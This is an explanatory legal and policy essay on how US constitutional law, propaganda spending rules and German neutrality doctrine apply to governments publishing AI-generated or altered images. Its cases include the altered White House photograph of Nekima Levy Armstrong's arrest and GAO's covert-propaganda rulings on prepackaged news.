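# Rules for governments using generative AI in official public communications

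## Official communications and synthetic media

Governments have long used posters, photographs, films and leaflets to inform and persuade people. Some now make part of this material with generative AI, software that produces images, video, audio or text on request. Legislators wrote many of the rules that apply before such software existed. In the United States, the main ones are constitutional law on government speech, limits on spending public money on propaganda, accuracy standards for federal information, the rights of people shown in images, and the duty to keep records. The European Union has added duties to label some AI-made content. An image that the White House published in January 2026 bears on most of the American rules.

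### The arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On Sunday, January 18, 2026, protesters entered Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota, during a service. One of the church's pastors is a local official of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Eleven days earlier, an ICE officer had shot and killed Renee Good, a Minneapolis woman. The following Thursday, federal agents arrested three participants in the protest, including Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP.

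According to an Associated Press fact check, published in the San Mateo Daily Journal as *FACT FOCUS*, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced Levy Armstrong's arrest on the social network X at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time. At 10:21 the account of Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression, her arms behind her back and an agent behind her. At 10:54 the official White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. Text on the White House image called her a "far-left agitator" whom agents had arrested for "orchestrating church riots", according to Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site. The digital-rights group EFF noted that her skin was also darker in the White House version. Vice President JD Vance reposted the White House version.

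The White House post did not indicate that the photo had been altered. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes a highly realistic image with no watermark or other sign of doctoring. Only other users alerted readers, through a Community Note on X that marked the picture as "digitally altered", according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026).

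Exposing the change took hours and very little technology. Noem's version was already public, so anyone could compare the two. The Associated Press found the agent's badge in the same position in both, and the same lights visible through a curtain to the left of Levy Armstrong's head, so they were not photographs of different moments. The Intercept's image searches for *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) traced the neutral version to Noem's posts and found no copy of the tearful version earlier than the White House's. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present, said she was calm throughout.

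A video that her husband had shot came out a day later. It runs for more than seven minutes, until agents lead her into a government vehicle, and she never appears to cry, according to Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*. One agent is also filming. When she asks why, he answers that the footage is "not going to be on Twitter" and that "we don't want to create a false narrative".

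It is much less clear how the White House made the picture. The Intercept first ran it through SynthID, Google's system for detecting the hidden signals its AI tools leave in images, and got a positive result. The Intercept ran further tests at Google's request, but the results were inconsistent, and one classed the tearful version as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy, and The Intercept rewrote its article and headline. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told CBS News in *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* that the method was unclear but that AI editing was likely, which is probably the right level of confidence. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for the main point, because the original photograph proves the picture false. If Homeland Security had never posted its copy, the public would have had a lawyer's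 word against the White House's picture until the family video came out.

Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, replied on X that afternoon: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." News organisations differed on whether this was an admission. Lead Stories wrote that the White House did not deny the alteration, while Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) described an indirect acknowledgement. Common Dreams quoted the CNN reporter Daniel Dale as saying that the White House had "confirmed" the fake, though its comment to Dale was a referral to Dorr's post. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message", and in the same email insisted that pictures of immigration detainees, which the president had just shown to reporters, "were not digitally altered".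 The White House therefore expects the public to treat some of its images as evidence and others not, but the arrest photograph had no label to show which kind it was.

The prosecution has continued. The Justice Department's *UNITED STATES vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* lists one count of conspiracy against the right of religious freedom at a place of worship and one of interference with that right. By November 2026 there were 38 defendants, and the court had held the first of four hearings on dozens of motions, many to dismiss, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). Kushner has called the image defamatory and prejudicial to a future jury. Whether the law gives the subject of such a picture any remedy is a separate question.

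### What counts as an official communication

An official communication is anything that a public body, or an official acting in that capacity, publishes to inform or persuade the public. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a tax leaflet and also a joke on a ministry's social media account, even one labelled a meme, because a public body publishes both and readers can trace both to it.

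Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has generated. Altered media are authentic material in which someone has changed the content, not only the technical quality. The two overlap in practice because the easiest way to alter a photograph is now to ask an AI system to do it, but people can also alter media by hand. The White House picture of Levy Armstrong is altered media whichever tool its maker used.

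Official uses of generative AI range widely. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, that the Trump administration has embraced cartoonlike visuals and memes on White House channels. Russia's embassy in Kenya released an AI video of Vladimir Putin as Santa Claus in which, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, India's prime minister receives a fighter jet and Ukraine's president is handcuffed. Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie as use of artificial content spreads* (2026) describes such posts as part of a growing trend among public figures and institutions. The same tools can also illustrate a brochure, translate a notice, draft a press release, speed up an emergency warning, supply an on-screen avatar to read the news from city hall, or clone an official's voice for a recorded message in a language the official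 doesn't speak. These uses attract less attention than the memes, but the stakes can be higher, because a wrong verb in an evacuation order can get people hurt.

Covert influence operations and election campaign material are not official communications, even when officials are behind them. Forbidden Stories' *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* describes a network called "The Company", run by Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, whose operatives worked on election campaigns in South Africa, Namibia and Madagascar and used smear campaigns and fabricated documents. The Alliance for Securing Democracy reported that Kremlin-linked operations combined AI-generated content with bot networks during Germany's 2025 election campaign. Such operations depend on the audience not knowing that a state is paying for them, so their material cannot be held to the standards of a public body speaking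 in its own name. The usual responses are counter-intelligence, sanctions and platform enforcement. A domestic agency that secretly plants its own message in the press is an intermediate case, which US law treats as covert propaganda for which the agency remains answerable. In election campaign material, the speaker is a party or candidate. For example, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which released a deepfake of the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer in 2025, is a party committee and not a public body. Ministers and presidents running for re-election also speak as candidates in their campaign advertisements, which are subject to campaign law. The boundary is less clear when a candidate uses the office's staff or accounts.

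### How far an edit goes

People who argue about "AI images" from governments often mean very different things by the term. It helps to rank the images roughly by how far they depart from what a camera recorded.

- A technical correction changes how clearly the picture shows its subject. A press officer brightens an underexposed photograph of a flooded street.
- A cosmetic edit tidies a detail on which nobody would rely. The same officer erases a litter bin from the edge of a minister's portrait.
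- A composite joins material from separate sources. Russia's embassy in South Africa once posted what it presented as a Ukrainian F-16 that Russian forces had shot down. According to 112.ua's *Russian diplomats spread fake news about F-16*, the photograph showed a US Air Force jet lost in 2019, with Ukrainian symbols added to the tail. The finding comes from a Ukrainian government centre, which is hardly a neutral party.
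- A change of meaning leaves most of the picture alone and alters what a viewer would conclude from it. The tears on Levy Armstrong's face are the example.
- Full generation has no photograph underneath. On September 13, 2026 Russia's embassy in South Africa posted a picture of Putin taking a selfie with nine other leaders at a summit of the BRICS group of states. Summers, in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake*, reported that it contained an invisible AI watermark and two presidents who had not attended.

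Only technical corrections clearly fall outside altered media, but a correction made with AI can change an image's content even when it is meant only to improve quality. Traditional brightening or cropping works with what the camera captured, while an AI sharpening tool generates plausible detail to fill in what the camera missed. If a police force sharpens a blurred security-camera still this way and publishes it in an appeal for witnesses, the face may have features that the camera never recorded.

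Cosmetic edits are also awkward because whether a detail matters depends on what people use the picture for. Smoothing the skin in a minister's portrait is vanity, but the same edit changes the meaning of a photograph released to show the recovery of a head of state whose health is in doubt. The F-16 image is similarly ambiguous because it is a composite by method, but the added symbols change its meaning entirely.

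The scale is useful for describing an edit but is a poor guide to how misleading the edit is. The Santa Claus video is at the far end because AI made all of it, yet it is hard to imagine a viewer mistaking it for news footage. The Levy Armstrong image is closer to an unaltered photograph but more deceptive, partly because so much of it is real. The badge, curtain and lights come from an actual arrest, which makes the one false part more believable.

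### Who is speaking, whether it is true, and how it was made

Much of the confusion comes from conflating who is speaking, whether the content is true, and how someone made it. Hypothetical cases show that the answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others.

Labelling AI-generated content does not ensure that a government message is accurate. Suppose a health ministry publishes a poster, clearly labelled as AI-generated, that gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. A parent who follows it may still harm a child. Now suppose a city uses AI to translate its notice about contaminated tap water into Vietnamese and posts the accurate translation without a label. A rule requiring labels might count this as a violation, even though residents who read it learn exactly what they need to know. Detection tools also miss some misleading messages. If a transport department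 posts a photograph of an empty motorway as the effect of yesterday's strike, when a staff photographer took it on a public holiday two years before, no detector will find a problem, because the photograph is unaltered and only the caption is false.

A message can also be accurate but falsely attributed, as when a prankster clones a mayor's voice to read out the correct opening hours of the polling stations.

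Separating the speaker, the content and the method simplifies the dispute over the arrest photograph. The speaker is not in doubt, because the post came from the official White House account. The content was false about how Levy Armstrong behaved, true about her arrest, and contested about the "riots". The method remains uncertain, but the picture would be just as false if a staff member had painted the tears by hand.

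Dorr's reply about memes is best read as an argument that a meme can't be false because it makes no factual claim. That defence works well for the cartoons. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that calling the image a meme looked like an attempt to cast it as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, and so shield the White House from criticism, but that the purpose of this image was "much more ambiguous". Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House team, acknowledged that people who live online will recognise a meme at once, while "your grandparents" may not, because it looks real. An official account reaches both groups, and the second will take a realistic picture of an arrest on a government page as a report of an arrest. They will learn that it was a joke only later, if at all.

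Existing law tends to address the source, accuracy and production method of a communication separately. The US restriction on covert propaganda concerns who is speaking. The US federal information quality standard, which requires agencies to keep what they disseminate objective and useful, mostly concerns truth. The EU's labelling duties depend on how someone made the content. A communication can therefore fully satisfy one set of rules and fail another.

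Even establishing who is speaking, seemingly the easiest of the three, takes some checking. Before attributing the Putin selfie to the embassy, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) confirmed that the embassy's website linked to the account that posted it. Presidents' posts are harder to classify. Two days before the Levy Armstrong post, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated picture on Truth Social of himself holding an American flag in Greenland beside Vance and the secretary of state. WTOP News' *Trump posts a doctored photo of the Obamas and Air Force One* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he posted a falsified image of Barack and Michelle Obama boarding a presidential plane covered in graffiti. Whether such a post is government speech or the president's personal speech depends on which accounts count as official, and the answer determines which of the rules, if any, apply to it.

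## Government speech and its limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts hold states and cities to the same rule. The amendment gives little help to people who object to what an official account has published, because under the government speech doctrine the Free Speech Clause does not restrict the government's own speech.

### How courts decide who is speaking

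Pleasant Grove City, Utah, has a public park with donated monuments, including a Ten Commandments monument from 1971. Summum, a small religious organisation, asked to add a monument displaying its Seven Aphorisms. The city refused, and a federal appeals court ordered it to accept, reasoning that officials may not favour one private speaker over another in a public park. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with the city. The Court held that a city choosing permanent monuments for its park is speaking for itself, whoever paid for them, and that the Free Speech Clause limits only government regulation of private speech. It reasoned that officials could hardly govern if every citizen had a right to stop them expressing a view. Justice Breyer later gave the example that Boston could not easily congratulate the Red Sox if it also had to pass on the views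 of Yankees fans.

Cases are harder when private people supply the message. In *Walker v. Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), Texas had rejected a specialty licence plate showing the Confederate flag. The justices held that the plates were the state's own speech, partly because a state board reviewed every design and had turned down at least a dozen. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Patent and Trademark Office had refused to register a rock band's name, The Slants, because it considered the name disparaging. The office argued that registration turns a trademark into government speech. The justices disagreed, because the office registered all kinds of marks and normally ignored their viewpoint.

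The Supreme Court drew on its earlier government speech cases in *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022). Boston let private groups raise flags on a pole outside City Hall. It had approved 284 ceremonies and refused none before it rejected Camp Constitution's request to fly a Christian flag. Breyer's majority opinion considered three types of evidence: the history of the kind of expression, the public's likely perception of who is speaking, and how far the government shaped or controlled the message. History favoured Boston and perception was inconclusive. Boston's lack of control decided the case, because the employee who handled applications had never looked at a flag beforehand. The Court held that the flags were private speech and that Boston had unlawfully discriminated against a religious viewpoint.

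Lawyers have complained that the three factors produce inconsistent results. The Boston Bar Association's *Supreme Court Muddies the Waters Around the Government Speech Doctrine* notes that the trademark office also reviewed and rejected proposals. History and perception outweighed that control in *Matal*, but control outweighed both in *Shurtleff*, the Boston case. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result in *Shurtleff*, objected that censors control speech too. Britain's Lord Chamberlain once licensed plays and banned several by George Bernard Shaw, but nobody thinks that licensing the others would have made them the government's own speech. Alito would find government speech only where a government purposefully expresses its own message, through people authorised to speak for it, without abridging private speech.

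### The case for a right to mislead

The doctrine supports a short argument that officials may publish a deceptive AI image:

1. The government may choose its own message.
2. A synthetic image on an agency's account is the agency's message.
3. So the First Amendment does not forbid the image.

The justices wrote in *Summum* that a government "is entitled to say what it wishes", but this gives the first premise limited support. The leading cases were about which viewpoints a government could promote or turn away, and none concerned a government that faked evidence. A defender can correctly reply that truth makes no difference under the Free Speech Clause, because an official falsehood doesn't by itself stop anyone else from speaking. But the fact that this clause does not apply gives the government no right to lie. Alito noted in *Shurtleff* that the Supreme Court has neither accepted nor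 rejected the idea that governments have First Amendment rights. The legal scholar Helen Norton (2018), in *Government Lies and the Press Clause*, takes the firmer view that the government has none when it speaks.

The White House's picture of Levy Armstrong is easy to classify as government speech. Officials chose the image, so whether software drew the tears matters no more than who paid for the Ten Commandments monument. Reposts are less clear. Under Alito's approach, a government can adopt a private person's work as its own message only if the maker gives up control of it, and a supporter whose meme an agency reposts usually keeps control of the original. The case for government speech is weakest when an agency chatbot answers residents in text no official has read. Boston lacked control over the message, and the agency has little here. It is also hard to find a purposeful message in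 a sentence that no person composed. But the answers aren't any private citizen's speech, so courts would probably attribute them to the agency.

The conclusion is too broad even if both premises are accepted. The premises establish only that the Free Speech Clause does not require a government to be truthful or balanced. The First Amendment also forbids the establishment of religion, and *Summum* expressly applies that limit to official speech. Officials can violate the Free Speech Clause itself when they use falsehoods to punish a critic.

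### Voters as the check

The justices' main answer to concerns about this freedom is the ballot box. Breyer wrote that the Constitution relies on it "first and foremost" to check the government when it speaks. This check works well for opinions, since a resident who dislikes a flag on City Hall, for example, can see it, knows who put it there and can vote accordingly.

A fabricated photograph is different because voters cannot respond to a falsehood they do not know about. In an article first published by The Conversation, Norton writes that anger at official lies about Vietnam contributed to Lyndon Johnson's decision not to seek re-election in 1968, and that disapproval of the Watergate lies helped bring about Richard Nixon's resignation. But the public could react only once the lies had come out, and by then many people had died in Vietnam. The Levy Armstrong image was discredited within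 hours because another department had already posted the original. When a government publishes pictures from inside a detention centre or after a military strike, there may be no independent picture to compare them with.

Voters may not know when the government is speaking. *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) concerned beef advertisements that a federal programme controlled but that credited "America's Beef Producers". The majority held that the advertisements were government speech whether or not viewers recognised them as such. Justice Souter argued in dissent that a government that relies on political accountability should have to identify itself as the speaker. Congress limits the use of public money for covert propaganda, which partly meets his concern.

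The objection weakens the idea that elections make other rules unnecessary, but it doesn't mean judges should police the truth of everything officials say. If they did, any disputed budget forecast or vaccine leaflet could become a constitutional lawsuit, and judges would be ruling on current political disputes.

### Constitutional limits on official lies

Norton argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What the Constitution Can—and Can't—Do About the Government's Lies* that an official lie violates the Constitution when it deprives people of their rights as effectively as official action would. For example, police do this when they invent a search warrant to get into a house, and prosecutors do it when they send witnesses fake subpoenas threatening fines and imprisonment.

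The Due Process Clause, the broadest of these limits, forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without fair procedures. Norton's book chapter *The Government's Speech and Due Process* examines how the government's speech can do this. The Knight essay raises the question of whether a false official hurricane warning would violate the clause if people or emergency crews changed their plans and someone died. The same question would arise if an emergency agency posted a synthetic video of floodwater, and a court would have to trace the death to the video. Damage to reputation alone usually does not violate the clause.

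The Equal Protection Clause would apply if officials altered pictures by race, for instance by darkening only Black suspects' skin. A plaintiff would need to prove discriminatory intent. Viewers who find such a picture degrading generally cannot sue, since the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Wright* (1984) that stigma gives a right to sue only to people who were themselves denied equal treatment by the government.

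Retaliation is the closest fit for the Levy Armstrong picture, which followed a protest. Norton's historical example is the Mississippi State Sovereignty Commission, which in the 1950s and 1960s spread false accusations about civil rights workers to their employers, families and neighbours to try to silence them. A similar claim today faces two obstacles. Prosecutors say that the conduct inside Cities Church was a crime and not protected protest. Some federal appeals courts, such as the Fourth Circuit in *Suarez Corporation v. McGraw* (2000), require a threat, coercion or intimidation when the alleged retaliation consists only of official speech. A mocking picture may not meet that standard, even if it is cruel.

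All three limits require an identifiable victim. A lie that slightly misleads the whole country, or that shields officials from blame, may not injure anyone in a way a court can trace. Norton concludes that the government's "most catastrophic lies may be those especially resistant to redress".

Statutes can prohibit some government speech that the Constitution does not. Illinois bars police from deceiving minors during interrogation, for example by claiming to have incriminating evidence that doesn't exist. That law would seem to clearly prohibit an officer from showing a 15-year-old an AI-made security camera image that places the teenager at the crime scene. A federal statute makes it a crime to pass off a fake weather forecast as an official one. In September 2019, Trump showed reporters an official map of Hurricane Dorian on which someone had extended the storm's path into Alabama with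 a black marker. No prosecution followed, and the Justice Department, which would have brought one, answers to the president. Norton therefore also stresses remedies that do not depend on prosecutors, including congressional oversight, censure and protection for whistleblowers.

### Congress, agencies and the President

Congress has wide power to restrict what federal agencies publish because it creates them, defines their tasks and funds them. Agencies have no established free speech right to assert against it. Justice Alito observed in *Shurtleff* that the First Amendment's text seems to exclude such a right for the federal government, because it restrains Congress and other federal bodies. Press officers have no personal First Amendment defence either, since employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens. Alito left open whether states might have speech rights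 against the federal government, so a federal statute requiring Texas to label its AI images would face objections that a similar statute for the Department of Homeland Security would not.

The President is harder to regulate because the Constitution creates the office and assigns it duties that involve communication: reporting to Congress, recommending laws and receiving ambassadors. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace in their passports, because it made the executive branch contradict the President's position on who was sovereign there. Anyone defending a president's freedom to publish synthetic images would start from that case. They could reasonably worry that a hostile Congress would weaken the presidency if it could edit the President's messages.

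By contrast, *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) upheld a law that took custody of Nixon's presidential papers. The justices weighed how far the law kept the executive from performing its constitutional functions, and whether an overriding need justified the intrusion. A duty to label AI images would probably pass this test, because the President could still publish any picture and would only have to disclose how it was made. The passport law contradicted the President on a matter the Constitution leaves to the President alone, but presidents have no comparable authority over whether a photograph is real. A general ban on false presidential statements would be far more vulnerable, because it would put prosecutors and judges in charge of reviewing political claims. The REAL Act, a bill on labelling the federal government's AI content, is closer to a labelling duty than to a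 general ban. A law meant to cover the President may also need to say so explicitly, because in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) the Supreme Court declined to treat the President as an "agency" under a general statute that did not mention the office.

### The President's own account

These rules assume that the President is speaking as President, which is uncertain for much of what Trump posts on Truth Social. Three posts from 2026 show the range.

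- On June 29 the White House posted on X a picture of a golden eagle attached to the Truman Balcony, calling it "A Golden Gift to the White House". Trump posted the same picture on Truth Social. Henderson (2026), in *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US*, reported that it was AI-generated.
- In late September Trump posted an altered photograph of himself with China's president, Xi Jinping. The Danish newspaper B.T. printed it beside a genuine photograph from the news agency AFP, and Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, noted that several details did not match.
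- In mid-October he posted before-and-after pictures of a restored White House column. Reddit users noticed that the steps on either side of the restored column did not match in number, and Google's detection tool classed the picture as "made or edited with OpenAI". The Verge broke the story, which gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) summarises.

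Reports agree that the Xi photograph misrepresents who was there, but disagree about what changed. According to gen-ai.news' summary of a PetaPixel report, *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), analysts concluded that Harp, a Trump aide, had replaced an official. Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*, identified the official as Monica Crowley, the chief of protocol, and described the new figure as a younger woman resembling Harp. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* added that both first ladies were missing from the altered image. No one has confirmed which tool the editor used.

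The best available test for whether an official's social media activity counts as government action comes from the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Lindke v. Freed* (2024). The official must have had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and must have purported to use that authority in the post. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, ran a Facebook page with pictures of his daughter and his dog alongside city news. He deleted critical comments by a resident, Kevin Lindke, and then blocked him. Because the case concerned blocking critics and arose under a statute on state and local officials, the test applies to a president's pictures only by analogy. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Trump had acted officially in blocking critics on Twitter, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision as moot in 2021.

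The Xi photograph clearly falls within the President's authority, because receiving foreign leaders is part of the job. The column does too, almost as clearly, if the President is speaking about work the administration is carrying out on a government building.

It is much less obvious that Trump purported to use this authority. Accounts that belong to an office and pass to the next holder speak for the government. Trump's account carries his personal name and dates from a period when he was out of office, which makes it more like Freed's page. A label identifying the page as personal would create a heavy presumption that its posts were private. Without one, the content and function of each post matter most. The Supreme Court contrasted a mayor who suspends parking rules in a post available nowhere else, which is plainly official, with a mayor who merely shares an existing announcement. None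 of the three pictures had legal effect. Trump could have posted the column to take personal credit, and the eagle duplicated what the White House had already published.

Staff involvement, however, suggests official speech. In *Lindke*, the justices remarked that an official who uses government staff to post "will be hard pressed to deny" that it was government business. The article *Trump Aide*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Harp is the main staffer who helps Trump post, though White House officials say that he also posts alone. The White House once blamed an unnamed staffer for "erroneously" posting a video with a racist clip of the Obamas. The legal status of a post may therefore depend on who published it, which outsiders cannot see. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), a case about criminal immunity, the Supreme Court also assumed that most of a president's public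 communications fall at least within the outer edge of official duties. On balance, the Xi photograph looks official, while the column could be official or private. Goldman, in *Supreme Court Addresses When Government Employees' Social Media Accounts are State Action*, complained that *Lindke* offers only the "barest-bones outline" of a test, and the difficulty of classifying these posts supports that criticism.

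Neither classification makes the pictures unlawful, but the objection to a statute against them depends on which one applies. If the post is official, the objection is the separation of powers. If it is personal, Trump has the same free speech rights as any other citizen, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished people for lying about military medals. All nine justices accepted that the government may punish lies that do enough harm, but they did not agree on how much harm is enough.

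### Germany's duty of neutrality and objectivity

German constitutional law sets many limits on government speech that American law leaves to voters to enforce. In 1985, after producers adulterated wine with diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, a federal ministry published a list of affected wines and their bottlers. Some bottlers sued, and in June 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the government but set conditions for publishing such information. The authority must act within its responsibilities, and its information must be accurate and objective. Where facts remain uncertain, officials must investigate as carefully as the circumstances allow and tell the public about the uncertainty. They must correct information once it proves wrong. In a decision the same day about warnings against the Osho religious movement, the court barred the state from portraying a religious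 community in a defamatory, discriminatory or distorting way.

A stricter duty applies when officials speak about political parties. In 2015 the education minister, Johanna Wanka, used the ministry's website to show a "red card" to the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that had called a demonstration against Chancellor Angela Merkel under the same slogan. The court held in 2018 that Wanka violated the party's right to equal opportunity in political competition. A minister may rebut criticism of government policy with facts, but may not answer an unfair attack with another. Under that reasoning, "the memes will continue" would be no defence for a ministry that ridiculed an opposition party.

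Merkel lost a similar case in 2022. During an official visit to South Africa in 2020, the chancellor had called the election of a state premier with AfD votes "unforgivable" and said that the result must be reversed. The government published the remarks on its websites. The judges found, by five votes to three, that both the statement and its publication had violated the AfD's rights. Ministers may still campaign as party politicians if they do not use the authority or resources of their office.

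The two systems rest on different views of elections. American judges trust voters to correct a government that speaks badly, while German judges worry that a government can use public money and the prestige of office to influence the vote that is supposed to hold it to account. Judge Astrid Wallrabenstein criticised the German approach in her dissent in the Merkel case, arguing that governing in a party democracy is political and that citizens do not expect ministers to sound neutral. German law also has a gap similar to one in American law. A party, a business or a religious community can sue over an official statement that infringes its rights, but nobody could sue over a faked photograph of a restored column, because it infringes no one's rights.

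## Propaganda and the use of public money

Congress can restrain official messages without waiting for someone to sue, because it controls their funding. Since 1951 its annual spending laws have included a provision, called a rider, that bars agencies from using federal funds for "publicity or propaganda purposes" within the United States unless Congress has authorised it. Congress has never defined "publicity" or "propaganda", and a literal reading would be unworkable, since agencies have to explain their programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has worked out a meaning case by case, in legal opinions that members of Congress usually request.

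### What the ban covers

GAO applies the rider to three kinds of material, listed in its 2004 decision on Medicare videos, *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*.

- Self-aggrandizement is publicity that tends to emphasise the importance of the agency or activity in question.
- Purely partisan material is entirely political. Common Cause (2025), a watchdog group, quotes GAO's test: the material must be "completely devoid of any connection with official functions".
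- Covert propaganda is material that an agency prepares or pays for without telling its audience. GAO calls the "concealment of the agency's role in sponsoring the materials" the critical element.

The tests for self-aggrandizement and partisanship are easy to pass, because almost any message about taxes, borders or hospitals has some connection with official functions, however much it flatters the party in power. In March 2004, GAO reviewed a government flyer and television advertisements about a new Medicare drug benefit and found notable omissions and weaknesses, but no violation.

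GAO is stricter about amounts. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonpartisan advocacy group, cites a 2017 opinion on similar spending limits in which GAO said that no amount is too small to be a violation, so even a like or a retweet counts. An agency therefore can't defend an AI image by arguing that it cost only a few cents.

### Medicare's reporters

The Medicare videos promoted the same drug benefit, which President George W. Bush had signed into law in December 2003. The Department of Health and Human Services hired the public relations firm Ketchum, whose subcontractor made video news releases. These kits for television newsrooms contained loose clips (B-roll), title cards with facts, and finished news reports with suggested introductions for the station's anchor to read. Both English-language reports ended "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Ryan worked for no news organisation and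 was paid with the department's money. According to the Medicare agency's list, 40 stations in 33 markets aired at least some of the material in early 2004. One station in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, used the suggested introduction in full.

The agency argued that it had labelled the kits, so the newsrooms knew where they came from. GAO accepted the clips and title cards because they were raw material for journalists, who knew the sender. It objected to the finished reports because they were meant for the 41 million people on Medicare, and viewers could not tell from them that the government had made them. Stations could have edited the reports, but this did not change GAO's conclusion because the agency had designed them to run unchanged.

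GAO relied on two older decisions. In 1986 it had objected to editorials that the Small Business Administration wrote for newspapers to print as their own, and in 1987 to opinion articles by consultants whom the State Department paid to support its Central America policy. Newspapers knew who had written the editorials but their readers did not, which is why GAO did not accept the labels on the Medicare kits as a defence.

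The agency also said that the reports took no position. GAO found them favourable to the law rather than strictly factual, but held that a violation did not require explicit advocacy. GAO would not have objected to the same reports if they had named their source.

### Later decisions

GAO decided a similar case in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (January 2005), concluding that news stories the White House's drug-policy office had distributed over three financial years were covert propaganda. Congress had told the office to run a national anti-drug media campaign, but that did not allow it to distribute stories that hid their source. *Video News Releases*, GAO's testimony on both cases, describes such stories as "intended to be indistinguishable" from independent television news.

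The Education Department's case involved a real commentator, the conservative broadcaster Armstrong Williams, who had a $240,000 contract to promote the No Child Left Behind education law. His audience did not know he was being paid. In September 2005, GAO found that this was covert propaganda, and it made the same finding about a department video promoting free tutoring. *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts* (Davis, 2006) reports that the department disputed both findings and that GAO rejected its defence in July 2006. Williams may well have believed what he said, but the violation was the undisclosed payment.

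By 2015 the method had moved to social media. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used Thunderclap to promote a rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. Thunderclap posted one short message to all of a campaign's supporters' accounts at once, according to Nextgov's *EPA broke the law with social media push, says GAO* (2015). The EPA's message began "Clean water is important to me" and went on to declare support for the agency's efforts, according to the International Business Times. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that sued for the records, cites GAO's figure that the message reached 1.8 million people.

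The supporters who shared the EPA's message knew that the agency had written it, but their followers saw only a friend's opinion. GAO (2015) held that this was covert propaganda, but that the EPA's hashtag campaigns were not. It also found that the EPA broke a separate ban on lobbying with public money by linking from a blog post to appeals to contact Congress.

The EPA (2016) replied that supporters had adopted the message as their own and were not mere "conduits", because they could reject or edit it and had to authorise the post themselves. It added that in 2009 GAO had cleared a Defense Department outreach programme for retired officers who commented on television. The adoption argument works best for people who rewrote the message. GAO's view seems better for those who posted the agency's words unchanged, because their followers had no way to learn who had written them.

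### The Justice Department's disagreement

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives executive agencies legal advice they treat as binding, rejected GAO's reading of the Medicare case in July 2004. A memorandum to agency lawyers in March 2005 repeated its view that covert propaganda requires both a hidden source and advocacy of a viewpoint. An agency could therefore distribute a purely informational video without naming itself. The office compared video news releases to printed press releases, which newspapers have long used without crediting the press officer.

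GAO had already answered that comparison. A press release gives reporters facts for a story they write themselves, whereas Medicare supplied the whole story and a supposed reporter. The Justice Department's test fits the ordinary meaning of "propaganda" better, since few people would call a notice of new office hours propaganda. But the test is hard to apply. A video can make only true statements about a new benefit and leave out its costs, and the officials who chose the facts would judge whether the result was informational.

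Congress mostly settled the dispute over prepackaged news stories in May 2005, when a spending law barred executive agencies from producing them for distribution in the United States unless the text or audio clearly states that the agency prepared or funded them. Later spending laws repeated the rule. It has no exception for neutral information, but the dispute still matters for other kinds of unattributed material, which the rule doesn't cover.

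### An AI presenter

Suppose the Medicare agency sends local TV stations a 90-second item about a free flu vaccine. The presenter's face and voice are AI-generated, and everything the presenter says is accurate.

If an AI-generated presenter begins with "This is a report from Medicare", the item is not covert propaganda. Viewers may mistake the presenter for a human, but they know the message comes from Medicare, which is all the rider requires.

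Suppose the agency cuts the opening line, so that its email to the stations still names Medicare but viewers aren't told the source. This would repeat the 2004 Karen Ryan case with an AI-generated reporter, and GAO would find a violation. The Office of Legal Counsel might accept the segment if it only explained where to get the vaccine, but not if it praised the administration for making the vaccine free. The 2005 rule requires a notice in both cases.

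In a third version, the agency is still unnamed and the presenter signs off as "Dana Cole, reporting from Washington", a journalist who does not exist. This strengthens GAO's case, because the item now credits the agency's message to an apparently independent person. But if a clear caption reads "Produced by Medicare" throughout, the invented journalist probably does not violate the rider, because viewers would know who made the report even though they were misled about Cole.

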